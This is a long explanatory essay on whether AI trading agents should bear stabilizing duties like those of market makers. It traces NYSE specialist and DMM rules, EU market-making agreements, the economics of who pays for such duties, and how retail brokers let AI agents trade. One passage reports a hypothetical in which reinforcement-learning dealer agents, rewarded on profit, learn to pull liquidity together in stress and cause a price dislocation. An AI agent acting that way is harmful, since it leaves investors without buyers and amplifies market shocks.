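# Should AI Agents in Critical Systems Carry Stabilizing Obligations Like Those of Market Makers?

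## What market makers do and what an affirmative obligation is

An old question in stock exchange regulation is whether market makers should have to counteract a shock, for example by buying while everyone else is selling. Market makers are traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell an asset, and who earn the difference between the two prices. Exchanges long gave certain market makers privileges and in return required them to keep trading when markets were under stress. Electronic trading removed most of the privileges, and the duties shrank with them. The same question now arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that take consequential actions, such as placing orders, with little or no human approval of each one. Some already trade without a person approving each order, and regulators have begun to ask whether developers could build such agents to dampen shocks instead of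 amplifying them.

### The order book and a large sale

Most stock exchanges match trades through an order book, a running list of offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks), each with a price and a quantity. The gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask is the spread. Anyone who wants to sell at once has to accept the bids in the book, starting with the highest and working down until the order is filled. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and in an order book it depends on how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell near the current price.

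In an invented example, a stock has a highest bid of $99.95 and a lowest ask of $100.05, so the midpoint is $100 and the spread is ten cents. A pension fund needs cash and sells 1,000 shares immediately. The table shows where those shares go if a market maker is bidding and if it cancels its bids just before the order arrives.

| Bid price | Other traders' bids | Market maker's bids | Fund sells, market maker present | Fund sells, market maker gone |
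|---|---|---|---|---|
| $99.95 | 0 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| $99.90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| $99.80 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| $99.50 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| $98.00 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| $95.00 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 |

With the market maker present, the fund collects $99,885 and the last trade takes place at $99.80, twenty cents below the midpoint. Without it, the fund collects $97,290 and the last trade takes place at $95.00, a fall of 5%. The company is worth the same in both cases, but the drop to $95.00 can trigger more selling. Some investors hold the stock with borrowed money and may have to sell when its price drops that far, and others run programs that sell after a sudden fall. Their orders then reach a book that the fund has already emptied.

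### Why a market maker wants to leave

The market maker that stayed now owns 900 shares, which cost it $89,895. If it resells them all at its own asking price of $100.05, it makes $150. If the stock drops to $98 before the market maker can resell, it loses $1,695, more than eleven times that profit.

A market maker can suffer that loss through adverse selection, which means trading with people who know more about the asset's value. The pension fund only wanted cash, but the market maker couldn't tell. If the seller had been a hedge fund that had just worked out that the company was about to lose its largest customer, the market maker would have paid almost $100 for shares that were already worth less. Inventory risk is the separate risk that what a market maker has bought loses value, for any reason, before it can be resold. This can happen even if no seller is better informed, for example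 when more sellers arrive who know no more than the first.

On a quiet day the spread covers both. Most orders come from people who are investing savings or raising cash, prices move little, and the market maker can usually resell within minutes. When prices fall fast, the next seller is more likely to have seen news that the market maker has not, each share held overnight or even for a minute can lose more, and buyers are scarce. Ten cents a share no longer covers the risk, so the market maker widens its spread, offers to buy fewer shares, or cancels its bids. Each of these responses makes business sense for the firm, but it comes when other traders most need a buyer. A voluntary liquidity provider, usually a high-frequency trading firm that makes markets without any obligation to continue, is free to do all three within a fraction of a second.

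The incentive to withdraw is the same when a learning system makes the market. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB) is a private body set up to raise standards of conduct in wholesale markets. Its review *AI in Trading* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two large corporate bond dealers independently deploy agents built with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Each agent sets its own spreads, order sizes and quotes with limited human input. If the two agents have similar structures and react to the same signal, they may withdraw together and cause a sharp, short-lived price dislocation. If the reward is trading profit, training will favour withdrawing when staying loses money, even if nobody programs the agents to do so.

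### Duties to act, duties to refrain, and halts

An affirmative obligation is a duty to act even when acting is unprofitable. For a market maker, that means quoting prices or trading against an imbalance. In the example, an exchange might require the market maker to keep a bid for at least 500 shares within 1% of the current price at all times. The firm could still lower its bid from $99.95 as it bought, so the price would fall if selling continued, but in small steps with a buyer at each one. The rules that exchanges have written differ considerably in how strict they are.

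A negative obligation is a duty not to do something. The classic one forbids a market maker to trade for its own account when the public's orders can be matched with each other. For example, if one investor bids $99.90 and another is willing to sell at $99.90, the market maker must let them trade with each other. Without this rule, a trader at the centre of the market could step in front of the public whenever a trade looked profitable. Obeying it means giving up some potential income, while obeying an affirmative obligation can cost the market maker capital, which is why the question of payment comes up with affirmative obligations.

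A trading halt is a pause in trading, triggered by a large price move or ordered by an exchange. It applies to everyone but doesn't require anyone to buy. Suppose the market maker has left and the exchange halts the stock before it can trade more than 3% below $100. The pension fund sells 600 shares, the last of them at $98.00, and trading stops with 400 unsold. The pause gives people time to find out that nothing has happened to the company, and bids may well return.

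Nearly all the safeguards that trading firms place around AI models today are restraints. FMSB lists price collars, which block orders priced too far from the market, along with caps on order size and limits on the position a model can build up. These controls operate outside the model and check its output before an order reaches the market. They protect well against a model that trades erratically, but they can also interfere with an affirmative obligation. With a position limit of 500 shares, the market maker in the example would have had to withdraw its bid at $99.80, and the fund's last shares would have sold at $98.00. A duty to refrain is also much easier to put into software, because a hard limit needs no judgement, while a duty to act requires somebody to decide how much to buy, at what price, with whose money, and when to stop.

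### Stabilizing and pro-cyclical actions

A market maker's duty is one example of a stabilizing obligation, which is an affirmative obligation to act against a disturbance. In any system, an action is stabilizing if it makes the disturbance smaller and pro-cyclical if it makes the disturbance larger. Buying when a price is falling is stabilizing, while selling because it is falling is pro-cyclical. On a power grid, when a power station suddenly goes offline and supply drops below demand, a battery that discharges reduces the shortfall, while a solar farm that disconnects to protect its equipment increases it.

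The test is based on effects, regardless of motive. A market maker that cancels its bids has sold nothing and may only be protecting its capital, but its withdrawal counts as pro-cyclical because the next sale will move the price further than it otherwise would have. Honest errors count too. In FMSB's bond-market case, an agent treats a short-term price move as a signal without recognising that its own orders are causing it, so it trades faster and pushes the price further.

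Ordinary trading strategies can be stabilizing or pro-cyclical. Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker that has opened its platform to customers' AI agents, suggests having an agent buy "oversold" stocks and sell them when they recover, which is stabilizing as long as the cash lasts. It also suggests having an agent rebalance regularly toward the strongest opportunities in a sector, which is pro-cyclical if "strongest" means whatever has risen lately. Lawyers at the firm Husch Blackwell, writing about the service on LexBlog, mention a third use, which is buying a fixed dollar amount each time a stock drops by a set percentage. An agent following that instruction does some of what a market maker does when prices fall. But it has no obligation to keep buying, because its owner can disconnect it with one tap and is most likely to do so when losses mount.

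The test is hard to apply to markets because showing that an action shrank a disturbance requires knowing where the system would have been without it. Grid engineers have a target frequency to compare against, but a stock has no target price, so a fall from $100 to $95 may be a disturbance or the correct response to bad news. If the fall is correct, a trader who keeps buying at $99 delays it and loses money. Spreading a fall over smaller steps can still help by giving people time to judge which case they are in, but this benefit is harder to measure than the restoration of a frequency.

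### What AI agents do in markets today

Trading firms describe AI as a component of systems that people supervise. FMSB, drawing on discussions with its member firms, reported in February 2026 that none of the market-facing AI in wholesale markets ran with full autonomy, and that firms were not understood to use generative AI in direct trading. It illustrates the typical arrangement with a currency dealer quoting two-way prices. Large language models turn news and analysts' reports into signals. They are too slow to quote prices, so they operate several steps away from any client. Conventional models forecast prices and measure the dealer's exposure. Near the end of the process, reinforcement learning helps choose how to execute trades and how far to tilt the prices that clients see. Each order is then checked against fixed limits.

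Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, also said in a June speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her source was the FMSB review, so her statement is not independent evidence, and the review comes from an industry body whose members would bear the cost of new rules.

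Surveys point the same way. The most detailed is reported in *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, which ran it with some national authorities in the third quarter of 2025. The 728 responses listed 836 uses of AI, mostly drafting, data processing, coding and internal assistance. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. About 17% of the uses involved agents, by which ESMA means language models with access to tools that let them run code, use the internet or perform trades, but only 5% ran with a "human out of the loop". The sample is a poor guide to the firms that supply most liquidity. A third of the respondents had ten employees or fewer. Portugal and Malta accounted for 319 replies, while the Netherlands, where several of Europe's large electronic market makers are based, accounted for eight.

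More recent surveys find that more firms use AI but don't delegate much more to it. Mercer, a consultancy, surveyed 131 asset managers in February and March 2026 and found that 55% used AI in the investment process of at least one strategy, mainly for efficiency, analysis or as a "co-pilot", according to InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that four of the five most common uses across the industry were back-office functions. By late November, nearly half of the firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, had generative AI in production. That same month, traders who spoke to St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, pointed to the danger of rogue agents and the value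 of human relationships, though they have a personal stake in not being replaced. Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, a preview of a bond-trading conference in Boston, reports that firms there described live use in core trading as limited, but cautions that they may discuss only their more conservative projects on panels.

Retail brokers have moved faster. Robinhood launched its service on 27 May 2026, for equities only at first. A customer connects an outside AI agent to a dedicated account, and the agent can trade only with the money in that account. On 29 September Robinhood announced that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is roughly 200 uses per account a day, but it includes market data and portfolio look-ups, so it does not show how much the agents trade. Robinhood also announced agents built into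 its own app, which need the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says that continuous or scheduled trading is still to come.

Interactive Brokers, which offers access to more than 170 markets, went from requiring clients to approve every AI trade to letting some clients waive that approval in under five months (Interactive Brokers, 2026). When it connected accounts to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June, the client had to approve each trade. On 28 July it opened accounts to nearly any AI tool that supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to outside services. In October it began letting eligible clients authorize an AI to monitor more than 75,000 listed stocks, options and funds and submit trades based on criteria the client sets. *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language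 AI trading interface* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that these orders don't need individual approval. Charles Schwab has been more cautious. Its pilot began with a single AI model, which is barred from moving client funds (*Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money*, EconoTimes, 2026).

In April, Gong (2026) judged in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the most plausible near-term outcome was "bounded autonomy", in which agents work as supervised co-pilots and constrained execution modules. That still fits professional firms, but it fits retail brokers less well. The agents with the most freedom belong to small investors, who take liquidity far more often than they provide it, while the firms whose withdrawal would empty the order book keep AI under closer control.

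Robinhood's terms also put all the risk of outside agents' orders on the customer, and the company states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" those agents. The Husch Blackwell lawyers doubt that such terms settle who is responsible, since the agent's developer or the platform might still count as an adviser or broker under US law. Until a court or regulator decides otherwise, a retail customer would bear any duty to keep buying in a falling market, without a market maker's capital or the privileges that exchanges once gave market makers in return for that duty.

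## What the rules have required, from specialists to designated market makers

The clearest record of that bargain comes from the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Until 2008 it assigned each stock to a specialist, a member who ran the auction in that stock and had to keep its market "fair and orderly". Designated market makers (DMMs) then replaced specialists. Over the decades the rules came to rely less on judging how a trader had behaved and more on percentages that a computer can check.

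### How a broker became a dealer

*Exchange Markets* (1963), a chapter of a long study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the first specialists as brokers who looked after other people's orders. Until shortly after the Civil War, the NYSE was a call market. An official read out the name of each stock once or more a day, and brokers then traded all the orders they had collected for it. Continuous trading replaced the calls around 1870 and created two problems. An investor who would sell only at $50 might wait days for that price, and no floor broker could stand at the trading post that long, so brokers left such orders with a colleague who stayed there. There were also fewer buyers and sellers at any one moment than at a call, so a single sale could move the price a long way. Brokers came to prefer specialists who would use their own money to complete a trade close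 to the last price.

In 1933 the exchange's president told the Senate that a specialist "executes orders for other brokers". Around 1939 the exchange began to compel specialists to deal for their own accounts. It set their first capital requirement and withdrew the registration of some who dealt too little. In 1961 a successor told a House subcommittee that "the essence of being a specialist is dealing for his own account".

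Federal law, meanwhile, limited specialists' trading. According to a later SEC order (2006), Congress heard before passing the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 that specialists had joined in schemes to manipulate prices, and it considered barring exchange members from trading for themselves at all. It settled on a negative obligation, under which a specialist could trade for his own account only as far as was "reasonably necessary" to maintain a fair and orderly market. In 1937 an SEC official, David Saperstein, sent the exchanges an interpretation that applied this test to every trade. A specialist could not defend a purchase by showing that it had done no harm. Saperstein linked necessity to price continuity, meaning small price changes from one trade to the next, and to reducing temporary gaps between supply and demand. Both purposes appear in nearly every later version of the rules.

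### The Special Study and Rule 11b-1

By the early 1960s the specialist's duty to refrain was therefore part of federal law, while his duty to act rested on the exchange's own policy. The Special Study of Securities Markets (SEC, 1963) found that the NYSE's rules called such dealing merely "commonly desirable" and that the exchange tolerated large differences among specialists. It recommended that the SEC adopt its own rule imposing the affirmative obligation.

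The study drew partly on a sharp market fall in May 1962. Specialists as a group had no significant stabilizing effect in it, and they had been cutting their inventories since the end of 1961. "They get frightened," one specialist testified, as Time's *Wall Street* (1963) reported. The NYSE had been measuring specialists by a "tick test", which counted a purchase as stabilizing if it was made below the last different price, and a sale as stabilizing if it was made above it. The SEC rejected the test because it ignored the overall trend. During a day-long slide, a specialist could buy 100 shares on each small dip, sell them on each small rebound, and pass the test on every trade without absorbing any of the day's net selling.

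The study also asked for "continuity with depth", meaning a reasonable number of shares at each price, and for quotations that were "reasonable ones in view of market conditions and not merely nominal ones". It called for each specialist to have enough capital to carry at least 1,200 shares of every assigned stock, up from 400. The study warned that no system of dealers could prevent prices from changing under heavy public selling, and it expected less than Time implied in summing up the proposals as forcing specialists to buy when stocks were dropping.

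The SEC adopted Rule 11b-1 in 1964. The text on FindLaw, current in January 2025, still requires any exchange that registers specialists to have rules on five matters:

- minimum capital;
- the affirmative obligation, which is to engage in a course of dealings for the specialist's own account that helps to maintain a fair and orderly market, "so far as practicable";
- the negative obligation, which restricts other dealings to those reasonably necessary for that purpose;
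- the specialist's responsibilities as a broker;
- surveillance, with suspension or loss of the assigned stock for a substantial or continued failure to deal.

The rule specifies no price, quantity or length of time. It applies to a course of dealings, so no single sale by an investor obliges the specialist to buy. The only limit on the specialist's duty is the phrase "so far as practicable", which left the exchange to decide afterwards whether a specialist had done enough.

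### Rule 104 and trading with the trend

The NYSE put both obligations into its Rule 104 and added detailed limits on trading in the direction the price was already moving. Under the version in force until 2006, as the SEC set it out, a specialist who was building a position could not buy above the last sale price. If the last sale had been at a higher price than the one before, he could buy no more than half the shares on offer at that price.

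Suppose a stock traded at $50.00 and then at $50.10. A specialist who owned shares and wanted more could not pay $50.15, and at $50.10 he could buy only half of what sellers were offering. The limits were looser when he was reducing a position. He could sell below the last price if he needed to and a Floor Official, a member with supervisory powers, approved. After such a sale, he had to return as a buyer if the imbalance suggested that prices would keep falling. Floor Officials could also approve exceptions to the limits on buying, and those limits were more flexible in thinly traded stocks.

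These limits stopped specialists from making a price move worse, but how much they should buy when prices fell still depended on the broad standard.

### The Hybrid Market of 2006

In March 2006 the SEC approved the NYSE's Hybrid Market, in which the exchange's computers matched electronic orders automatically and specialists could also trade by algorithm. The NYSE argued that the old limits suited a market where a person could watch each price change and call an official over. In December the SEC approved a new version of Rule 104 that removed most of those limits.

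A specialist could now reduce a position at any price without approval. He could also add to a position freely as long as he did not reach across the market. He could, for example, buy from someone who sold to his published bid. In active stocks, which included all S&P 500 stocks, he could even reach across and buy at a rising offer if he then returned to the market as a seller of a comparable amount. The exchange issued a guideline price for his return. If his trade was for at least 10,000 shares or $200,000 and took more than half of the published quote, he had to return at once. The rule thus allowed a pro-cyclical trade on condition that a stabilizing one could follow. The old limits still applied to less active stocks. In the last ten minutes of the day, a specialist who already owned shares could not normally buy at a new high for the day.

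The SEC also ended Saperstein's trade-by-trade test. The negative obligation remained, but the exchange would now look for patterns in a specialist's trading.

George Rutherfurd was the only outsider to comment, in five letters. He called the change a "de facto abandonment" of the specialist's mandate to trade against the price trend. He argued that a pattern of trades could look harmless even if many of the trades were unnecessary, and pointed out that a specialist's algorithm could easily check each one. The SEC replied that the speed and volume of trading made it impractical for specialists to judge each trade, and that specialists had lost much of their informational advantage.

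Rutherfurd's argument was stronger on the tick limits, since a program needs only a few recent prices to apply them. The SEC's answer is more persuasive on whether a trade is "reasonably necessary", which is much harder to code. The SEC approved the permission to reach across only as a pilot and ordered the NYSE to report whether prices kept moving in the same direction after such trades.

### What changed in 2008

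Two years later the NYSE proposed to abolish the specialist role. Its New Market Model, described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange, LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008), took effect that October as a pilot and became permanent in 2015.

The plan removed the negative obligation. Specialists' algorithms had received information about incoming orders before other traders did, but a DMM's algorithm would get the same data as the public and no sooner. The NYSE reasoned that a restraint designed for traders with privileged information had lost its purpose. Unlike the specialist, the DMM would not act as agent for the public's orders. The plan also ended, almost unnoticed, the specialist's duty to take the other side when the exchange's system executed an order against a published quote that was no longer available. The NYSE explained that its systems could now identify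 whose quote it was.

Rule 11b-1 still contains the negative obligation, but it covers members who register as specialists, and the NYSE designated its DMMs as market makers under the Exchange Act.

The affirmative obligation stayed, in much the same words. DMMs must maintain a fair and orderly market "in so far as reasonably practicable", which implies price continuity with reasonable depth and smaller effects from temporary imbalances. The SEC notice repeats that it is "commonly desirable" for them to deal when these are lacking, the phrase that the Special Study had criticized 45 years earlier. Elsewhere the NYSE said more bluntly that DMMs were to bridge gaps "by purchasing when no one else is buying" and by selling when no one else was selling. This is a stabilizing obligation, but the rule did not specify how much DMMs had to buy or sell.

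DMMs also kept the duty to return to the opposite side of the market after buying at the offer or selling at the bid. To help them keep trading under stress, the NYSE required each DMM firm to hold liquid assets that typically far exceeded the regulatory minimum for brokers, according to a later SEC notice.

### The quoting percentage

The main addition in the 2008 proposal was a minimum quoting time. A DMM firm had to quote at the national best bid or offer, the best price on any US exchange, for at least 10% of the trading day in stocks averaging under one million shares a day and 5% in more active ones. The NYSE has since raised these minimums to 15% and 10%, the latter being 39 minutes of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day.

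To calculate a DMM's daily score, according to the SEC notice, the exchange averages the share of the day for which the DMM displays at least one round lot, normally 100 shares, at the best bid and the share for which it does so at the best offer. A DMM at the best bid for 6% of the day and at the best offer for 4% scores 5%. Hidden orders don't count. The exchange then averages the daily scores over the month, and then across all the firm's stocks in the same activity class.

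This averaging makes the percentage a weak safeguard in a crash. Under the 2008 formula, a DMM that scored 6% on twenty days and 0% on the twenty-first would average 5.7% and pass. A bid for 100 shares earns the same credit as one for 10,000, and a quiet minute counts as much as a minute of panic. The percentage measures whether a firm is regularly competitive, which helps with ordinary trading costs. Any obligation to stabilize the market has to come from the broad standard.

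### Depth guidelines and the open and close

Two other parts of the rule come closer to the old idea of continuity. Each day the exchange gives the DMM a depth guideline for every stock. The exchange calculates how far the price moves over a run of trades of a given size and compares the result with the guideline. Both figures depend on the stock's recent price, volume and daily range, so the exchange expects smaller moves in a calm, heavily traded stock than in a volatile one. However, the SEC notice presents the guideline as support for the general standard, with no fixed minimum like the one for quoting.

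DMMs also set the price at the opening, at the close and when trading resumes after a halt. Each time, the exchange shows them the combined buying and selling interest, and they choose a price at which the orders can trade. If a DMM expected a stock to open far from its previous close, it had to publish a likely price range first. In the NYSE's 2008 rule text, "far" meant more than $2 for a stock priced between $50 and $99.99.

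The same rulebook allowed a senior exchange officer to declare an "extreme market volatility condition" before the opening for that day's session. The declaration could suspend the duty to publish a likely price range and the need for a Floor Official's approval, so that stocks could open faster. It did not release DMMs from their general obligation.

The 2008 model let DMMs file a "capital commitment schedule" with the exchange, a hidden list of how many shares they would buy or sell at each price. The exchange's computers could then draw on it without waiting for the DMM. The schedule is close to a reaction function written down in advance, and a regulator could in principle have set minimum quantities for it. But the NYSE made it optional, and each DMM decided what to put in it.

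### The 2010 quoting bands

Other rules cover registered market makers in general, including those with no assigned stock. Before 2010, many met the requirement to quote both sides of the market by posting stub quotes, which are quotes very far from the market price, such as a bid of one cent. After trades occurred at such quotes in the crash of May 2010, the exchanges proposed minimum quoting bands. The SEC approved them that November, and they took effect in December.

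For the large stocks and funds then covered by individual circuit breakers, a market maker had to post its bid within 8% of the national best bid and its offer within 8% of the national best offer. Near the opening and the close, when those breakers did not operate, the limit was 20%. For other exchange-listed stocks, it was 30%. A quote could drift a further 1.5 percentage points from the best price before the market maker had to replace it, so a quote posted at the 8% limit could end up 9.5% away.

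These limits removed absurd prices but required market makers to do little to support a falling market. In the earlier example, with the best bid at $99.95, an 8% band would have let the market maker keep its bid at $91.96, lower than every other bid in the book. The pension fund's sale would still have ended at $95.00. The band also moves with the market, so if the best bid drops to $70, the lowest permitted bid drops to $64.40.

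Newer rulebooks keep the same structure. In April 2025 NYSE Texas, a sister exchange, introduced rules that combine a general duty to help maintain fair and orderly markets with a requirement to post two-sided quotes within a set percentage of the best price, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Texas Rearranges Market Maker Rulebook*. Changes to the DMM's own duties have concerned particular products and procedures. The NYSE proposed separate requirements for exchange-traded products, such as funds that trade like shares (SEC, 2019). In 2023 it proposed further amendments to Rule 104 and an introductory programme for DMM firms in those products, according to another SEC document.

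### The European agreement

The European Union chose to set market makers' obligations by contract. Its MiFID II directive, which has applied since January 2018, covers investment firms that use algorithms to pursue a market-making strategy. The definition of algorithmic trading does not depend on the technique, so it includes firms whose quotes come from a learned model.

Under a separate EU regulation, 2017/578, a firm must sign a written market-making agreement with a trading venue if, on half the trading days in a month, it trades for its own account and posts firm two-way quotes for at least half of the venue's continuous trading hours. The quotes count only if the two sides are of comparable size (differing by no more than 50%) and at competitive prices (within the maximum spread that the venue sets for firms under such agreements).

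Once it has signed, the firm must quote in this way for at least half of the continuous trading hours each day. It cannot make up for an absence by quoting more on other days that month, as a DMM can, but it may choose which hours of the day to cover. The amount of quoting that triggers the agreement is nearly the same as the amount the agreement requires, so a firm that signs is mostly obliged to continue what it was already doing. A firm that never quotes for more than 45% of the day does not have to sign.

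The European 50% is not necessarily stricter than the American 10% or 15%, because a DMM's quotes count only when they match the best price in the country, while a European firm's count anywhere within the venue's maximum spread.

The regulation lists the "exceptional circumstances" that suspend the duty:

- extreme volatility that sets off the venue's volatility controls for most instruments in a trading segment;
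- war, industrial action, civil unrest or cyber sabotage;
- disorderly trading, with evidence such as serious system delays or multiple erroneous orders;
- problems that prevent the firm from managing its risk prudently, such as a failed data feed, trouble with capital, margin or clearing, or a short-selling ban that stops it from hedging;
- for instruments other than shares and similar products, a period in which regulators have suspended certain transparency rules.

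A fall in one stock, however steep, does not suspend the duty to quote, but a fall across the whole market can. In the less extreme conditions that the regulation calls "stressed", venues that must run market-making schemes have to offer firms incentives to keep quoting. Europe therefore relies on incentives for part of what the NYSE's standard required.

### From a standard to a number

The older rules also used numbers to set the specialist's resources, such as capital for 400 shares, or to limit his trading, for example to half the shares on offer. But his duty to support the market remained a question of judgement. Since 2008, percentages have increasingly defined the duty itself, so a firm can know in advance exactly what it must do, and an exchange can use a program to check compliance.

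Practice may have changed less than the wording, because the Special Study found that the NYSE had applied the broad standard loosely even when specialists were at their strongest. Still, none of the quoting percentages rises when prices fall faster. Of the rules in the table, only the two general standards and the duty to return depend on whether there is a disturbance or on the trader's own part in one.

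| Rule | Who has the duty | What they must do | What triggers it | What excuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 11b-1 and Rule 104, until 2008 | The specialist in each stock | Deal for their own account to help keep the market fair and orderly | Poor price continuity or depth, or a temporary imbalance | "So far as practicable", with no list of exceptions |
| Duty to return, 2006 version | The specialist, later the DMM | Quote on the other side of the market | Their own trade across the market at a worse price | Smaller trades allow a delay, up to a guideline price |
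| DMM general standard, since 2008 | One DMM firm per stock | Maintain a fair and orderly market and set opening and closing prices | Poor continuity or depth, an imbalance, and every open and close | "In so far as reasonably practicable" |
| DMM quoting percentage | The same firm | Quote at the national best price for 15% of the day in less active stocks and 10% in more active ones (originally 10% and 5%) | Nothing: it applies every month | Averaging over days and stocks hides absences |
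| Quoting bands, since 2010 | Registered market makers on US stock exchanges | Keep a bid and an offer within 8%, 20% or 30% of the best price | Nothing: it applies throughout regular trading hours | Trading halts |
| MiFID II, since 2018 | Algorithmic firms that already quote regularly | Quote both sides for half of each day's continuous trading hours | Nothing, once the firm has signed | The listed exceptional circumstances |

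## Who pays for the obligation, and how electronic trading removed the payment

A market maker required to quote better prices than it would choose loses money on some trades, and somebody has to cover the loss. For many years the NYSE covered it with privileges instead of cash, but narrower spreads and faster competitors made those privileges worth much less.

The economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of the loss in 1985. It deals only with adverse selection and leaves out inventory risk.

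### Break-even quotes

Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal probability. A fraction *a* of the traders who arrive are informed, meaning they know which. They buy if the share is worth $101 and sell if it is worth $99. The others trade for reasons of their own, such as investing savings or raising cash, and are equally likely to buy or sell. The market maker can't tell who is informed, and its only cost is what it loses to informed traders. Competitors would undercut any quote that made a profit on average.

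An order to buy is a sign that the share may be worth $101. If it is, all the informed traders buy and so do half of the others, so the next trader buys with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, which equals (1 + *a*)/2. If the share is worth $99, only half of the uninformed traders buy, and the probability is (1 − *a*)/2. Since both values were equally likely beforehand, the chance that the share is worth $101, given that somebody has just bought, is (1 + *a*)/2. Its expected value is then:

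101 × (1 + *a*)/2 + 99 × (1 − *a*)/2 = 100 + *a*

A market maker that sells at this price breaks even. The same reasoning for an order to sell gives a break-even bid of 100 − *a*. The half-spread, the distance from the midpoint to either quote, is therefore *a* dollars. If 10% of traders are informed, the quotes are $99.90 and $100.10. Out of ten trades, the market maker earns an average of ten cents a share on the nine with uninformed traders and loses 90 cents a share on the one with an informed trader, so its gains from the uninformed traders equal its loss to the informed one.

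### What a fixed spread costs

Now suppose the exchange caps the half-spread at ten cents. A limit on the spread is the most common affirmative obligation in the major stock markets, according to *Minimum obligations of market makers*, a study published by the UK government. On a day when 10% of traders are informed, the cap costs the market maker nothing, because it would quote a ten-cent half-spread anyway. Then rumours circulate about the company, and the informed share rises to 40%. Out of ten trades, the market maker now earns ten cents on six and loses 90 cents on four, for a total loss of $3.00, or 30 cents per share traded.

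| Share of traders who are informed | Break-even half-spread | Average result per share at a ten-cent half-spread |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 cents | Profit of 5 cents |
| 10% | 10 cents | Zero |
| 20% | 20 cents | Loss of 10 cents |
| 40% | 40 cents | Loss of 30 cents |

In this model, the obligation affects the spread only when market makers lose money by meeting it. When they can break even on a ten-cent spread, competition already keeps the spread at ten cents or less.

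The 30 cents goes to the market maker's customers, who all trade at a price 30 cents better than the break-even quote. Four in ten of them are informed, so 40% of the subsidy goes to people who trade on better information and don't need help.

The first row of the table shows one way to finance the loss. On calm days, when 5% of traders are informed, a market maker that can still charge ten cents earns five cents a share, so the profit on six shares covers the loss on one share traded under stress. But a rival with no obligation can quote a half-spread of five cents on calm days and take all of that business. The market maker therefore needs either some protection from competition, to keep its profit, or direct payment. Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2012), in *Market Making Obligations and Firm Value*, concluded that a regulator who imposed such a duty without compensation would drive market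 makers out of the business and reduce liquidity.

Market makers can profit from volatile markets. LaBranche, the specialist firm with the most NYSE stocks in 2004, blamed its falling revenue partly on low volatility, according to Mondo Visione, a publisher that covers exchanges. When uninformed selling causes a dip, the price tends to recover, and a specialist who bought during the dip can resell at a profit. The heavy losses come when the price falls and stays down.

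### The specialist's privileges

The specialist's protection came from the way the NYSE organized trading. As Mondo Visione described the system in 2005, the exchange gave each stock to only one specialist firm. The specialist could see all the electronic orders waiting in the stock, while the public saw little beyond the best prices. Brokers with large orders gathered at his trading post, so he also heard about buying and selling interest that wasn't on his screen. He earned commissions on orders he handled for others, and he could trade for himself whenever he saw a profit, within the limits of the negative obligation.

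In the model's terms, much of this reduced the fraction of informed traders the specialist faced. He knew more than an outsider about who wanted to trade. He also met the same brokers every day and could punish one who had misled him by giving that broker less information or a worse price next time. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) cites theoretical work in which this threat lowers adverse selection and so improves liquidity. It also cites research on a less attractive advantage. Floor traders could see an incoming order before deciding whether to take the trade themselves or leave it to investors whose orders were already waiting.

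Other investors thus paid for the specialist's obligation, through wider spreads on calm days and through the specialist's practice of taking good trades and leaving bad ones to the public. These payments were not itemized, so it was hard to know whether investors were paying too much. Some specialists also took more than the rules allowed. In 2004 five of the seven remaining firms agreed to pay more than $240 million to settle charges that they had traded ahead of customers' orders between 1999 and 2003.

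Regulators openly described the arrangement as rewards in return for services. Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2008), the order that approved the change from specialists to DMMs, an exchange may reward market makers for what they contribute, but "such rewards must not be disproportionate to the services provided". The SEC compared the two qualitatively, without putting a dollar value on either.

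### What price continuity cost the specialist

A price continuity rule costs the market maker more than a cap on the spread, because its losses grow as selling continues. With 40% of traders informed, one sale lowers the expected value of the share in the example to $99.60, and a second lowers it to $99.31. If a continuity rule lets the market maker reduce its bid by only ten cents at a time, from $99.90 to $99.80, it loses 30 cents on the first share and 49 cents on the second. Dutta and Madhavan analysed such limits theoretically and predicted that they would move profits from market makers to both informed and uninformed investors.

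Panayides (2004) measured the cost in *The Specialist's Participation in Quoted Prices and the NYSE's Price Continuity Rule*, a draft of a paper published in 2007 as *Affirmative obligations and market making with inventory*. He used NYSE records from November 1990 to January 1991 and separated the specialist's trading when the rule was binding from his trading when he was free to trade as he liked. The rule was binding when, for example, the best bid from the public was so far below the last trade that the specialist had to post a higher bid of his own.

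In 35 actively traded stocks, specialists lost an average of $5,558 a day when the rule was binding and made $6,640 when it was not. Their overall profit averaged $1,599 a day (the draft's averages do not add up exactly). Losses under the rule therefore offset more than four-fifths of what they earned by trading freely. Specialists built up unwanted positions when the rule was binding and unwound them when it was not. These patterns cancelled out in the totals, which explained why earlier researchers had found so little sign that specialists managed their inventory.

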